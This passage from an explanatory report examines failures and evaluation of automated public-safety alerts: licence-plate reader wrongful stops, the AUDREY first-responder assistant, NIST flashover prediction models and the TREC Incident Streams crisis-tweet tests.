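These changes to messages would not have helped at Antioch, where there was no message to correct, but a display of camera coverage might have. It would show on a floor plan which cameras are running gun detection, which are only recording or have failed, and which areas no camera can see. Like the status light that Copenhagen's call-takers lacked, it would help staff judge how much the absence of an alert means. Nashville's staff could have used it before the shooting to find cameras without detection and turn detection on. Cameras still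 could not have seen a hidden pistol, so the school would still have needed guards, metal detectors or some other measure to cover the remaining gaps.

Baltimore County could also use such a floor plan display. Its school system says Omnilert uses more than 7,000 cameras, while the Inspector General reported 9,500. The figures may come from different dates, or detection may not run on every camera. Only staff and police should see the floor plan, since a student could use it to find places to avoid detection. Wider coverage also brings more false alerts. If alerts rise in proportion to cameras, going from 7,000 to 9,500 would add about 36%, and somebody could forward the image from any of these extra alerts to the police after reviewers had cancelled it.

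## Licence-plate alerts that leave out the context of a match

A licence-plate reader can send police after the wrong car even when it reads every character correctly. Unlike the software at Kenwood, which mistook one object for another, the reader used in Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020 got the characters right, but officers learned too late that the stolen vehicle with those characters was a motorcycle from another state.

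### From the camera to the patrol car

The Los Angeles police have about 1,500 in-car cameras that can read licence plates, plus 140 on vehicle roofs and 248 on poles. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) explains how they work. A camera photographs a passing vehicle and records the time and place. Software turns the plate into text and compares it with a *hot list* of plates that police are looking for. If the text matches an entry, an alert appears on the patrol car's computer.

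Many entries come from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database where police across the United States record stolen vehicles and plates. Other agencies' licence-plate readers then check for them.

Information can be lost or misread at each step. The software may read a muddy B as an 8. It may get the characters right but ignore the issuing state, although two states can issue the same characters. It may not check whether the wanted vehicle is a car or a motorcycle. The list entry may be out of date because the owner already has the car back. An officer who sees only a photograph and the word "stolen" cannot tell whether any of this has happened.

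### Aurora, 2 August 2020

On a Sunday morning, Brittney Gilliam was sitting in a parked Dodge Journey with four girls aged 6 to 17, looking on her phone for an open nail salon. Two officers pulled up behind her and got out with their guns drawn.

A licence-plate reader at a nearby junction had flagged the Dodge as stolen. The Aurora Police Department's *General Offense Hardcopy* (2021), a file of the officers' own reports, shows that Officer Darian Dasko recognised the alert because he had seen it several times in July. He kept the photograph from the alert on his screen and searched nearby car parks with a trainee. When they found the Dodge, they checked that its plate matched.

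This check could not have exposed the error because the photograph showed the same Dodge. The match proved only that they had found the car the camera had photographed. They needed to compare the car with the record of the stolen vehicle.

| | Car the officers stopped | Stolen vehicle on record |
|---|---|---|
| Plate characters | Same | Same |
| Issuing state | Colorado | Montana |
| Vehicle | 2009 Dodge Journey | 2000 Honda motorcycle |
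| Colour | Blue | Yellow |
| Theft | Reported 2 February 2020, car recovered by 5 February | 6 April 2020 |

A sergeant listening to the radio wrote that the two officers asked the dispatcher whether the plate or the vehicle was stolen, and that the dispatcher answered "the vehicle". This was true of the motorcycle. Dasko's own report mentions the dispatcher's confirmation only later, after he had begun to restrain Gilliam.

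Gilliam told Dasko that the car belonged to her sister and had been stolen "a long time ago". According to Reason's *The Cops Who Drew Guns and Forced an Innocent Family To Lie*, he ignored this and her offer to show him the registration. The officers made all five lie on the ground and handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls, aged 12 and 17.

Meanwhile, Officer Michael Enriquez ran the plate himself while driving to the scene. His search returned the Dodge's registered owner and the motorcycle's full record, and he radioed the discrepancy to the others. They uncuffed the girls, but Dasko took another six minutes to release Gilliam, according to Reason's review of the video.

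The repeated alerts in July made the error more convincing. A sergeant wrote that he "couldn't comprehend" how the car could be clear when the reader showed it as stolen, and officers told Gilliam that the car had been setting off police systems for some time. But the alerts probably all came from the same faulty match, so their repetition added no evidence that the car was stolen.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported a police statement that the earlier theft report on the Dodge may also have misled the officers. The newspaper said the motorcycle's theft was reported on the day of the stop, but the record Enriquez found dates it to April, which fits better with a month of alerts. That record has a validation date of 23 July, so it was not out of date, but it described a different vehicle.

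The camera had read the plate's characters correctly, and a sharper one would have produced the same match. Several officers nevertheless called the error a "misread", and Dasko asked the department's support staff to remove the Dodge from the system for that reason.

In January 2021, prosecutors declined to charge the two officers who began the stop. KPBS (2021) reported that the chief deputy district attorney called what happened "unacceptable and preventable" but not a sufficient basis for criminal liability. An academic his office consulted thought the officers had acted reasonably given their information and training. The police chief apologised and promised to look at new practices, but five months after the stop a spokesperson said the department had made no specific changes to its policy on such stops. Gilliam sued, alleging "profound and systematic" racism, and agreed to a $1.9 million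 settlement, which PBS reported in February 2024.

### An incomplete plate in Plymouth, Minnesota

In June 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a shop in Plymouth. The driver was Joel Feder, a motoring journalist who had borrowed the car from its manufacturer. In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, Feder (2026) traces the stop to a number missing from a police record.

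The manufacturer had lost a New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. Somebody entered it in the national database as 34 DTM, without the two small digits in the middle, and listed it as stolen instead of lost. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. Cameras from Flock Safety, which claims more than 5,000 police agencies as partners, matched his plate to the shortened entry. With two digits missing, the mistake could affect up to 100 plates in that series. An officer told Feder that police were tracking four other such cars in Minnesota that week.

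A company spokesman quoted in Schneier (2026), *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, said the software would have flagged the plate even if the "10" had been full size, although Feder first thought it had missed the small digits. Police often start with only part of a plate, so they want alerts on partial matches. This is a good reason to send the alert, but the officer needs to know that the match is partial. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* found no apparent distinction between partial and full matches in the alerts.

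The officers had the missing information in their app, which showed a close-up of all seven characters on the plate. The car's vehicle identification number (VIN) also came back clean when they checked it during the stop. They let Feder go after about an hour but warned him that police in the next town might stop him again. *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (Esterdahl, 2026) describes a similar stop in Nebraska, involving another journalist in a car from the same manufacturer's fleet. There, the police database could not verify the VIN, so the check that helped to clear Feder was unavailable.

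Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Feder in *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop* that an agency can suppress alerts on a bad entry, but only for itself. Only the agency that made the entry can correct it. A department that suppressed alerts for 34 DTM could also miss a car in the same series that had actually been stolen.

An entry can be hard to correct even when everyone can see the problem. *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Colorado driver whom police stopped repeatedly because a warrant listed a plate with both the letter O and a zero. No agency would remove the entry.

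### How often the alerts are wrong

Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts for stolen vehicles or vehicles linked to serious crimes and found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads. The department says officers took no enforcement action on the misreads because they checked the alerts first. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* reports that the alerts dated from 2023 and 2024, and that the system also failed to alert police to some wanted vehicles. The department is a Flock customer, not an independent tester, but it had little reason to make its own system look bad. Emails described by Carscoops (2026) show that Flock's engineers worked on the recurring errors.

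Flock has at various times claimed an accuracy of 93% to 99%. This is compatible with Roseville's figure because the company counts all the plates its cameras read, whereas Roseville counted only alerts. If cameras read a million plates, 20 of which belong to wanted vehicles, and 99% of readings are correct, the system produces about 20 correct alerts and 10,000 misreads. If one misread in 200 matches a plate on the hot list, there are also 50 false alerts, and about 71% of all alerts are wrong.

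The same reasoning applies to a claim by the company's critics. Jalopnik multiplies 20 billion readings a month by a 1% error rate to get 200 million mistakes. Most of those misreadings would match nothing on a list, so nobody would act on them. Langley makes this point too, and says the software withholds an alert if its confidence in even one character falls below a threshold, which he would not disclose. That should reduce false alerts, but it will also block alerts for some wanted cars with dirty or damaged plates.

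Langley also says that officers question fewer than one alert in a million, but he offers no data for this. The figure measures how often officers question alerts, not how often alerts are wrong. The officers in Aurora and Plymouth did not doubt their alerts until the stops were under way.

The Los Angeles audit independently measured a different error. In August and September 2025, officers confirmed 161 in-car alerts as accurate plate matches, then found that the vehicles were not stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles, so 32% of the 498 alerts with one of these two outcomes pointed to a car that was not stolen. That share is not an error rate for all alerts, because the department's records of what officers did are incomplete. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that police took no action on 4,575 of the 5,911 plates in the review.

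404 Media's headline goes further than the audit's key findings, which do not say that officers stopped all 161 cars. The audit did find that plates stayed on hot lists after police had recovered the vehicle or learned that it had not been stolen. The department blamed delays by other agencies and owners.

Los Angeles let its Flock contract expire after the audit. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributes the errors to Flock's cameras. But the audit counted in-car alerts, and Axon and Motorola supply the cameras on the department's vehicles. An outdated list will produce the same false alerts whichever company supplies the cameras.

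### What officers have to confirm

Police departments and vendors rely on officers to catch these errors. Los Angeles requires officers to try to verify an alert before a stop. Langley says Flock trains officers to look at the plate themselves and check that the NCIC entry is still active. A Flock spokesperson told CBS News that an alert should be only "one part of an investigation" (*Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop*, 2026).

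To check an alert fully, an officer has to compare the software's text with the actual plate, compare the vehicle and the plate's issuing state with the record, and find out whether the record is still correct. The photograph in the alert helps only with the first step, which may be why Roseville's officers could catch misreads. In Aurora, the photograph matched the car in every detail, and the evidence of the error was in a record that Dasko had not opened. In the 161 Los Angeles cases, even the record could have matched the car, and only the owner or the agency that made the entry might have known that the record was out of date.

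Time pressure encourages officers to make only the easiest comparison. A car can turn off the road and disappear while they read a database entry, as the Dodge did in July. But in both Aurora and Plymouth, the car was parked when police moved in. The Plymouth officers had been looking for the Range Rover for days and waited for Feder and his wife to come out of the shop, so they had time to compare "34 DTM" with the photograph. More time helps only if officers know what to look for, and the alert had already listed the plate as stolen.

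Once officers wrongly believe a car is stolen, their training also makes the error harder to correct. Aurora's officers learn to treat such a stop as "high-risk", which means drawing their weapons and ordering people out of the car. In Los Angeles, a high-risk stop can involve backup, air support and a supervisor. The suspect is then the person most likely to know about the mistake, but a thief might make the same protests.

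Officers may continue a stop even after they notice the error. In North Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in May 2024, a plate reader misidentified an 18-year-old's Dodge Charger as a stolen Dodge Challenger. The Police Funding Database records that officers quickly recognised the mistake but still ordered her out of the car at gunpoint and handcuffed her. She received $250,000 in compensation.

A better alert would show the database record beside the photograph, with the state, make, colour, date and reason for the entry, and would mark a partial match as partial. In Aurora, the officers would have seen a yellow motorcycle next to a blue Dodge. Automatically discarding every alert in which the vehicles differ would be risky, because thieves put stolen plates on other cars. If the alert shows the mismatch, the officer can consider whether the plate belongs to the car before deciding how to approach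 it.

Outdated entries need a different remedy. A Montana law, in the version published by FindLaw, requires police to update their readers' lists every 24 hours if an update is available. This gets corrections to the readers sooner, but does nothing about delays in making them. Langley suggests letting NCIC entries expire after a week or a month unless the agency renews them, and letting other agencies challenge an entry, which would disappear if nobody defended it. Both ideas would clear out old errors, but they would also remove entries for some cars that are still missing if a detective forgot to renew them.

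### The case for keeping the alerts

The best evidence that the alerts are useful also comes from the Los Angeles audit. In the two months, 337 alerts led to recovered vehicles, or about two recoveries for each alert on a car that turned out not to be stolen. Another 68 alerts led to 74 arrests. Police would probably have found some of the cars anyway, and the figures do not show how many, but an officer on patrol could not check every passing plate against a national list from memory.

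The evidence on missing people is weaker. Langley says a town could use the cameras only for Amber Alerts, which concern abducted children, and Silver Alerts, which usually concern missing older people. He estimates this would provide about half the system's value, but gives no count of people found. He also says police solved just over a million crimes with Flock in a year, but doesn't show how many they would have solved without it. The Los Angeles audit's key findings cover stolen cars, arrests and pursuits, but not missing people. Even so, the argument for partial matches is strongest in an abduction, when a witness may remember only three characters of the plate and police would accept many false alerts to find the car.

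In Oakland, California, Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, according to a police report summarised in Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. More than 620,000 of them, about 1,700 a day, were for stolen vehicles or plates. Officers left some of the stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because there were too many to handle, so a stolen car could pass a working camera and match a correct entry without an alert appearing on anyone's screen.

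## Choosing sensor data for firefighters: AUDREY and flashover prediction

Police in Oakland coped with too many alerts by switching some of them off. In the mid-2010s, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the US Department of Homeland Security began a more ambitious project to build an assistant that would decide which sensor readings each firefighter, paramedic or police officer needed. They named it AUDREY (Assistant for Understanding Data through Reasoning, Extraction and Synthesis). Nextgov's *NASA AI to power first-responder tech* (2015) described it as a way to "filter the clutter of available information".

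According to JPL's *A.I. Could Be a Firefighter's 'Guardian Angel'* (2016), sensors in a firefighter's clothing would report the wearer's position, heat in other rooms and dangerous gases. Mark James, the project's lead scientist, said AUDREY would have a record of everyone's role and give each person only "the relevant information that is appropriate for them".

### From a sensor to one person's screen

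*Intelligent Mobile Agent for Future of First Response* (Chow, Boustani and colleagues, 2018), a set of JPL slides, describes four steps. The software first finds the sensors relevant to an incident, then uses neural networks to classify their readings. Next, it reasons over an *ontology*, a formal map of things and the relations between them. For a house fire, the map might record that carbon monoxide is poisonous, that the hall leads to the kitchen and that a particular firefighter is in the hall. If a detector finds the gas in the kitchen, the software can infer that this firefighter is close to it. Finally, it combines the relevant information and delivers it to each person according to their role.

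The rules can include a level of confidence. On one slide, an expert's statement that a rule "sometimes" applies becomes a confidence of 0.6. The example seems to come from radar analysis, not firefighting, and its two versions don't match. In the English version, rule T2 depends on a signal's frequency, its time and apparently the interval between its pulses. The computer version uses pulse width, the condition for rule T3, instead of the interval. This may only be a mistake on the slide, but a similar mistake in a rule about gas could hide a warning from everyone the rule applied to, and the crew would have no reason to check the rule.

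The radio link would also limit which data arrived promptly. When bandwidth ran short, the system could send vital signs before video. That is sensible for monitoring an injured firefighter, but the delayed video might be the only sign of smoke on the stairs.

Edward Chow, who managed the project at JPL, expected AUDREY to detect gaps in its information. In AFCEA's *Advancing the State of Artificial Intelligence Assistants*, he said that if one copy of the software lacked a critical fact, it would request it from other copies. This could help when a sensor stops sending data, but not when the software already has a reading and has classed it as irrelevant to the person who needs it.

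### When a person's task changes

Suppose a fire crew is searching a house while a paramedic waits outside. The assistant sends heat and gas readings to the firefighters, who wear breathing apparatus, and patients' vital signs to the paramedic. When a detector in the hall measures a dangerous level of carbon monoxide, the assistant warns the crew but not the paramedic, because she treats patients on the pavement and gas readings would only distract her. Then a firefighter carries a child as far as the hall and shouts for help, and the paramedic runs in without a mask. The assistant still withholds the reading because it has her listed as a paramedic.

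This is an omission, even though every step worked as designed. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal it. If testers asked experts which items each role needs, the experts would probably mark gas readings as irrelevant to paramedics, and the test would count the omission as correct.

Selecting alerts by location would have warned her. The software could send a gas warning to anyone inside the building or near its entrance, whatever their job. JPL planned to track responders' positions, so AUDREY might have been able to do this, but neither JPL nor AFCEA explains how it would have handled a change of task. Satellite positioning is also unreliable indoors, and an error of a few metres could show the paramedic on the wrong side of the door. A safer rule would warn everyone at the scene about a few deadly hazards. Some people would get alerts they didn't need, so the list would have to be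 short to reduce the risk of alert fatigue.

### What the pilots measured

In June 2016, JPL demonstrated AUDREY at a meeting in San Diego, where it received sensor data and sent safety recommendations to a mobile device. The first pilot with an emergency service began in autumn 2017 at the 911 centre in Grant County, Washington, and concerned calls and text messages rather than firefighters' sensors. The department was still promoting this pilot in October 2018, when ExecutiveGov (2018) covered it. HSToday reported that the centre was still gathering data for a demonstration. John Merrill, who managed the project for the department, acknowledged that trained dispatchers could pick up cues that AI could not, for example when a domestic abuse victim might be disguising their distress on the phone.

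The second pilot took place in Ontario in April 2019 and used a dummy patient with chest pains. Route Fifty's *AI-enabled voice assistance for responders* (2019) reports that AUDREY had to transcribe voice commands, track doses, recognise medicines from photographs of the bottles and fill in the treatment record. The local paramedic chief said AUDREY had confirmed that a photographed drug was the right one. The article gives no accuracy figures for these tasks.

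The main finding was that paramedics had to hold the device in one hand and talk into it, when they needed both hands for the patient. By September 2019, the department's contract with JPL had expired and further testing was on hold. None of these accounts reports a later status.

None of them reports testing whether AUDREY withheld something a responder needed. The organisers of the Ontario exercise could have tested this by putting a drug allergy in the dummy patient's record and checking whether the warning reached the paramedic before the injection.

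### Heat detectors fail before the room ignites

Three of AUDREY's developers also worked on the narrower problem of predicting *flashover*, the almost simultaneous ignition of nearly everything combustible in a room. In *Predicting Rapid Fire Growth (Flashover) Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), they argued that extra sensors can overwhelm a firefighter, so software should work out which data matter. The model they trained to warn of flashover used video. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have built models that use a building's heat detectors instead.

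Firefighters can miss the signs of flashover when smoke blocks their view or they are busy searching for someone. Heat detectors could help, but NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger* explains that most are expected to work only up to about 150 °C, and flashover typically begins at around 600 °C. If a kitchen's detector fails at 150 °C and the temperature keeps rising by 5 °C per second, the detector provides no readings for the last 90 seconds before flashover.

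These gaps are more dangerous than random ones because heat causes them. Suppose a display shows the average of seven detectors, with the kitchen at 149 °C and the other six rooms at 40 °C. The display reads about 56 °C. When the kitchen detector fails, the reading drops to 40 °C, and the house appears to be cooling just as the kitchen becomes more dangerous.

### Inferring the missing heat from other rooms

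When a detector fails, NIST's models rely on the trend in its earlier readings and on readings from other rooms. An early version of P-Flash (Prediction Model for Flashover) estimated the missing temperatures. Later versions directly predict whether flashover will occur. In *Predicting Flashover Occurrence using Surrogate Temperature Data*, Fu, Tam and colleagues (2021) reported promising results on simulated fires, even without temperature data from the room where the fire started.

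In *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*, Tam, Fu and colleagues describe an improved version, P-Flashv2. They simulated 110,000 fires in a single-storey house with a detector in each of seven rooms, varying the burning item and when the doors and windows opened. They replaced a detector's readings with zeros after it reached 150 °C. The model receives five minutes of readings from all seven detectors and predicts whether flashover will occur within a set time of 30 or 60 seconds.

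A neural network first condenses each detector's readings into a list of numbers, *h*. The model then compares the lists to decide how much each room reveals about another. The weight of detector *j* when the model interprets detector *i* is

exp(*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(*h*ᵢ · *h*ₖ)

where the dot multiplies two lists into one number and the sum covers all seven detectors. With only three detectors and products of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. In a simulated kitchen fire with the bedroom doors closed, the dining room, living room and hall were the most useful substitutes for the kitchen's lost readings. When a fire started in a bedroom and all the bedroom doors were closed, only that bedroom's own detector was useful. A closed door therefore weakens the method, because little heat reaches the other detectors before the useful one fails.

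The model learns that a sudden zero from a detector means a room has passed 150 °C. Outside the laboratory, a flat battery could produce the same zero in a cool room, and a damaged detector might keep sending its last reading. The display should at least show which detectors have stopped, when, and how hot it was at the time, so that a commander doesn't mistake lost data for a safe room.

### Simulated fires and real burns

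NIST tested both versions of P-Flash on 13 fires that the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories had set in a real house with the same layout. The researchers applied the 150 °C limit to the recordings afterwards, so no detector actually failed. NIST also developed FlashNet, a model for several house types.

| Model | Simulated training fires | Accuracy on simulated fires | Result on real burns |
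|---|---|---|---|
| P-Flash (2021) | 4,033 in one house | About 86%, one minute ahead | Good in open areas, but almost never detected an imminent flashover in a closed bedroom |
| FlashNet (2022) | Nearly 25,000 in 17 types of home | Up to 92.1%, 30 seconds ahead | Not yet tested in August 2022 |
| P-Flashv2 (2023) | 20,683 in one house | 87.7% at 30 seconds, 89.5% at 60 seconds | 82.7% at 30 seconds, 85.6% at 60 seconds |

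The first model may have failed in bedrooms because temperatures rose nearly twice as fast in the real burns as in the simulations. In the earlier example, the kitchen took 90 seconds to go from 150 to 600 °C. A closed bedroom heating twice as fast would take 45 seconds. A model that relied on the slower timing would give its 30-second warning 60 seconds after the detector failed, which is 15 seconds after the bedroom had flashed over.

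P-Flashv2 did much better. At the 30-second setting it recognised every flashover in the 11 real burns that had one. At the 60-second setting it missed one bedroom flashover at first, but predicted it 45 seconds ahead. Eleven fires are still a small sample, and a model that missed 24% of flashovers would have about a 5% chance of catching all 11.

The other two burns were kitchen fires that never reached flashover. At the 60-second setting, P-Flashv2 wrongly predicted flashover at 10 of the 16 moments tested. The kitchens had begun to cool, but their detectors had already passed 150 °C, so the model had no readings of the cooling. It had also been trained only on fires that started on the floor, and these started in raised cabinets. A crew that acted on the warning might have abandoned a search in a house that was becoming safer.

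The simulations could not have shown how common such false alarms are, because Tam and colleagues trained and tested the model only on the 25,853 of 110,000 simulated fires that reached flashover. A "false alarm" in their simulated results is therefore a warning that came too early. At the 30-second setting, for example, it might come 45 seconds before flashover, which would be little problem for a firefighter.

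The published recall is also uncertain. Tam and colleagues report 96.9% for simulated fires at the 30-second setting, or about one miss in 32. Their appendix lists 84.6% for predictions made 30 seconds before flashover and 93.8% for those made 15 seconds before. These average 89.2%, or about one miss in 9. Both 96.9% and 89.2% are consistent with the overall accuracy of 87.7%, so readers could not detect the discrepancy from the accuracy alone.

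Even a correct warning may leave too little time to escape. Tam and colleagues estimate that a firefighter crawling under the heat takes 10 seconds to cover 3 metres, and so can cover about 9 metres in 30 seconds. The simulated house is almost 14 metres long. A 60-second warning would usually be enough to get out, provided the firefighter receives it at once and the way is clear.

The researchers' definition of flashover may not suit every building. They counted a simulated fire as a flashover when the hot gas under the ceiling reached 600 °C, although published estimates range from 450 to 771 °C. The 2025 study *Qualitative Analysis of Ventilation Position and Dimension Effects on Compartment Fire Dynamics* reports that in some thin-walled compartments flames burst out when the gas was below 525 °C, because the hot walls also radiate heat. In such a building, a model that predicts when the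 gas will reach 600 °C could warn firefighters too late.

### Work since 2022

P-Flashv2 works for only one house and needs a heat detector in every room, but fire crews rarely know the layout of a burning home in advance. NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters* describes FlashNet, which handles different layouts by representing detectors as points on a graph and the relations between them as lines. FlashNet missed fewer flashovers than the five models the researchers compared it with, and the next step was to test it on real fires. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cost-Effective Data-driven Approach to Flashover Prediction across Diverse Residential Layouts*, adapted a similar model to new layouts with much less additional data.

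*Machine Learning Based Forecasting for Building Fires* (Tam, Fang and Ding, January 2026) still described this work as a series of research efforts. Simpler tools for combining data are already in use. *FireOPS* (2026) describes a platform run by volunteer firefighters in Perg, Austria, with records of 233 incidents from a flood in September 2024. The paper reports lessons learned and does not claim that the platform speeds up responses.

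### What responders want

For *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx held ten group sessions with 40 Dutch fire-service staff in 2024 or shortly before. The sessions were about AIDA, a decision aid that the Rotterdam-Rijnmond safety region was developing. Most participants were dispatchers (19) or incident commanders (17), and only three signed up as firefighters, so the sessions provide more evidence about control rooms and command posts than about crews inside buildings. The results are preliminary, and participants responded to scenarios rather than using a working system.

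In one scenario, some workers are missing after a fire in an industrial building. AIDA searches drone video for people and summarises what it finds. Participants thought this could give them a better overview, but one feared that being prompted to look for people would mean "you no longer see the rest of the information". A highlighted civilian on the roof could draw attention away from a gas tank beside the fire. Another participant worried that they might assume the pictures were current or that the drone had filmed everything.

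In the other scenario, procedure calls for two fire engines but AIDA recommends one. Participants were uneasy about sending less help on the advice of software. Dispatchers currently believe the caller until they have evidence otherwise, and one asked what to do if a caller reported a raging fire and the system advised a smaller response. Staff also feared being blamed for following bad advice or for failing to act on information the system had shown them.

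The planned design gives dispatchers and commanders access to all the data, so they could in principle find information that was left out. It also adds an officer to monitor the data and pass on what they need. Participants wanted this officer to understand both jobs well enough to know what each person needs at any moment. The officer would still select data by role, but could change the selection after seeing a paramedic head for the door. The officer would need time to watch for such changes, and planting errors in the data during exercises could test whether the officer notices them.

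Responders' tolerance for error depends partly on how researchers ask about it. In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 responders in eight countries about robots that identify objects, hazards and their positions. On average, the 20 who gave a figure wanted 74.6% accuracy before they would trust this information and 67.8% before they would find it useful. The researchers recruited the respondents through professional contacts, and most already had a favourable view of robots, so other responders might demand more.

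Four respondents said they currently receive information by vibration, but 11 included vibration in their ideal system, which might suit a firefighter who can't look at a screen. One of the two who gave no percentage would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew how reliable the information was. Responders could not learn that from an average, because reliability varies with the fire. P-Flashv2's accuracy on the real burns was above both of the survey's thresholds, but in the two cooling kitchens its 60-second predictions were right only 38% of the time.

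## Ranking public messages in disasters: the TREC tests

NIST has 136,263 tweets from 98 crises for testing software that picks urgent messages out of social media, whereas it had only 13 real burns for testing its flashover models. A person judged how urgently an emergency officer should see each tweet. NIST collected this data between 2018 and 2021 for Incident Streams, part of its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests in which it gives research teams the same search problem and scores their answers.

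Most of the systems in the earlier cases ran alone, and people discovered their errors through an inquiry, a lawsuit or a mistaken police stop. In Incident Streams, many filters process the same messages, so researchers can count the urgent ones each filter drops or ranks too low.

### What each filter had to do

NIST's *Overview* of the first year describes fifteen test events and about 20,000 labelled tweets. Teams received a stream of tweets about each event, and their software had to assign each tweet a priority and one or more of 25 message types.

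Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff list the types in *Incident Streams 2020*, ranging from requests for rescue to expressions of sympathy. They call six of them "actionable" because assessors gave tweets of those types the highest average priority. The six are requests for rescue, requests for goods or services, calls to evacuate, emerging threats, new incidents within the crisis (such as people trapped) and services on offer (such as a shelter).

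In most years the software gave each tweet a priority score from 0 to 1. The organisers converted the scores into four levels: low (up to 0.25), medium (up to 0.5), high (up to 0.75) and critical (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2022, *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End*). A critical tweet might ask for rescue or report a second gunman. In the first two years, about 10% of the tweets contained actionable, high-priority information.

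The organisers filtered the tweets before any team saw them. In 2021 they typically gathered millions for each event, removed near-duplicates and released a sample of up to 50,000. A tweet that said "we're on the roof, please hurry" without naming the storm might never have entered the test.

### How people labelled the tweets

NIST paid assessors who had experience analysing text but were not necessarily emergency staff. Each received two hours of training and practised on tweets from the 2012 Colorado wildfires. They saw each tweet as it appeared on Twitter, with its pictures, and chose its types and priority. One assessor usually labelled a whole event to keep the judgements consistent.

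From 2020, the organisers released more tweets than assessors could read, so they used *pooling*. They took the tweets that each system ranked highest, by priority and by message type, and gave the combined set to the assessors. For the Beirut explosion, teams received 50,000 tweets and assessors labelled 500.

Pooling is standard practice in search research, and it finds far more urgent tweets than a random sample of the same size. But if every system ranked a plea for help near the bottom, probably no assessor would read it, and it would not count as a miss. The published recall therefore covers only urgent tweets that at least one system ranked high enough for an assessor to read, or that an assessor occasionally read by chance.

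In 2021 the organisers tested the effect of labelling more tweets by taking the top 20 from each ranking instead of the top 10. The order of the systems hardly changed, but their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell in all 13 events that assessors had labelled at both depths. The systems had assigned lower confidence to the additional tweets, and the unlabelled tweets may be even harder for them.

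### A score for alerts

In 2019 the track introduced a measure called Accumulated Alert Worth (AAW), which rewards correct alerts and penalises missed or needless ones. Zahera, Jalota and colleagues (2020), in *I-AID*, give the formula. In plain notation, it is

AAW = ½ × (average points for urgent messages + average points for routine messages).

A priority score of 0.7 or more counts as an alert. The points for each message are as follows, where *C* is the credit for identifying its types correctly.

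| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent message | α + (1 − α) × *C* | −1 |
| Routine message | −log(δ/2 + 1), but never below −1 | *C* |

Zahera and colleagues do not define α or δ. The example below assumes that δ counts the needless alerts since the last correct one and that the logarithm is natural. It also assumes that the software identified every message's types perfectly, so *C* is 1 and α makes no difference.

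| Invented message from a flood | Urgent? | Software's score | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family on a roof in Mill Lane, water rising | Yes | 0.9 | Correct alert | 1 |
| Strong smell of gas in the school shelter | Yes | 0.4 | Missed | −1 |
| Photograph of the flooded high street | No | 0.8 | Needless alert | −0.41 |
| "Praying for everyone tonight" | No | 0.1 | Correctly no alert | 1 |
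| Link to a donation page | No | 0.2 | Correctly no alert | 1 |

The urgent messages score an average of 0 and the routine ones 0.53, so the AAW is 0.27. Catching the gas leak would raise it to 0.77, while suppressing the alert about the photograph would raise it only to 0.50.

The difference grows when urgent messages are rare, because the formula averages the two groups separately. With 100 urgent messages and 900 routine ones, and the same perfect type labels, each miss lowers the score at least nine times as much as a needless alert. Software that never raised an alert would score 0 at best, and −0.5 if it also got no credit for its type labels.

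Most systems in the second 2019 test were close to that −0.5. Zahera and colleagues compare their own model, I-AID, with the results.

| System | AAW, urgent tweets only | AAW, all tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Median entry | −0.92 | −0.46 |
| Best listed entry (nyu-smap) | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| I-AID | 0.20 | −0.15 |

If a correct alert earns between 0 and 1 point, these scores imply that an entry with the median score raised alerts for only 4% to 8% of urgent tweets. The best listed entry raised them for 44% to 88%.

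I-AID was the first system to score above zero on urgent tweets, so it caught at least 60% of them. But its overall score implies an average of −0.51 on routine tweets. Since a needless alert loses at most 1 point, I-AID must have raised alerts for at least half of the routine tweets. An officer using it would have had to read most of the stream. The comparison with other systems may be inexact, because Zahera and colleagues decided which tweets deserved an alert based on their type rather than the assessors' priority labels.

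### High accuracy, few urgent messages

The 2020 results show that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to its performance on urgent tweets. The table covers two editions of the test, whose scores are not directly comparable. F1 runs from 0 to 1.

| Edition and entry | Accuracy | F1, all types | F1, actionable types |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020, a simple baseline (baseline.low) | 94% | 0.03 | 0 |
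| June 2020, University College Dublin, run 1 | 90% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| September 2020, University College Dublin, run 1 | 85% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| September 2020, ufmg-sars-test | 83% | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The baseline had the highest accuracy of any June entry but identified no actionable tweets correctly. This was possible because most tweets do not belong to a given type, so a system that answers "no" is usually right. Buntain and colleagues added the F1 scores because, for emergency staff, "missing actionable information is a much more serious failure than returning noise".

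Even F1 does not fully match that priority, because it weights precision and recall equally. For a single message type, an F1 of 0.32 could mean that the software found 19% of the relevant tweets with no false alarms, or that it found all of them but about four in five of the tweets it flagged were irrelevant. A fire service might accept the second result and reject the first.

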